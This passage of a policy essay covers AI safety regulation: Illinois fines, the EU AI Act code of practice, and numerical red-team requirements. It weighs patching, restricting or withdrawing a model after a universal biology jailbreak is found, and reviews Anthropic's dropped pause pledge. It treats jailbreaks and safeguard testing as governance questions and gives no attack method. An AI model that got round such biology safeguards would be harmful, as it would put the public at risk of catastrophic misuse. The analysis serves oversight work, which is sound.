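Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first cap is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A critical audit report could cost a company more than that if customers, investors or other regulators took notice.

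The European Union asks for more in one respect. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks have legal duties under the EU AI Act, and can demonstrate compliance by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A regulator can therefore judge the framework against those criteria, not just against the company's own wording. But a framework that describes a sensible process doesn't prove that the resulting safeguards work.

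There are good reasons not to write a fixed level of difficulty into law. Attackers' tools improve, a suitable test for biology may be useless for cyberattacks, and legislators can't revise a statute for every new jailbreak. A law could instead make each developer state a numerical requirement before testing, and have the auditor check that the company met it. A regulator could reject a requirement that was too easy. This would leave the technical details to people who can update them, and prevent a developer from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results.

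### After a failed test

If a red team finds a universal jailbreak for biology in a model that is already public, the developer can patch the safeguards, restrict what the model does, withdraw it, or keep offering it unchanged.

Patching the safeguards takes the least work if the problem is specific and the developer can fix it quickly. The developer then has to test again, because its earlier results apply to safeguards it has replaced. Under the illustrative requirement, it needs another 29 testers and must publish a record of the first failure.

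If the developer can't fix the problem in time, it can restrict biology answers to vetted users or pass biology questions to a weaker model. Some legitimate researchers would lose access or get worse answers, but everybody else could keep using the product. How much time the developer has depends on how close it already was to its risk threshold. In the safest case of the earlier simulation, it had four months and could reasonably try a patch first. In the riskiest case, it had four days and would need to impose restrictions at once.

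Withdrawing a model makes sense when the weakness affects many subjects or the developer can't restrict the dangerous ones separately. Developers can withdraw only hosted models, and doing so can't take back answers that people have already saved. Some users would move to competitors with worse safeguards. That is a reason to compare the risks before withdrawing a model, but a company can use the same reasoning to avoid ever withdrawing one.

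Illinois law wouldn't require any of these choices. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly requires that harm has already happened. A red team's discovery of a universal jailbreak wouldn't count, and neither would its use by thousands of people if no catastrophe followed. Unless the developer's own framework specifies a response, the developer decides what to do.

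### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a commitment for the most serious failures: it would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had written the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led the development of the new policy. Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. A RAND report had described the strictest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

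These reasons support different conclusions. If a company can't tell whether it has reached a threshold, it needs better tests or a more cautious threshold. That uncertainty isn't a reason against pausing once the danger is clear. The argument about other companies is more relevant to whether to pause, because a pause by one developer might leave less careful competitors in the lead.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It can resume without that argument if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its promise to match careful competitors also applies to models that could greatly speed up AI research. A failure of the safeguards against biological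 weapons wouldn't by itself trigger either commitment. Anthropic does promise to maintain its existing protections against those weapons, but Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't maintain them. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

Critics object that being free to pause is very different from promising to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. thezvi complains that Anthropic also changed some of the old requirements "when inconvenient". People who relied on those assurances now have less reason to trust new ones.

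The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic relax its protections if competitors weren't adopting equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a commitment it wouldn't follow. But they argue that a broken pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway would probably attract less. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if competition is the underlying problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

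The argument from competition is strongest against a pause in all development, which could make a company lose its position in the industry. It is much weaker against temporary restrictions on one subject in one product. Anthropic stayed in business after launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to a less capable model. It could therefore promise to restore that restriction whenever a universal jailbreak for biology stays unfixed for more than a stated number of days. Its competitors wouldn't have to agree, and outsiders could check whether it kept the promise.
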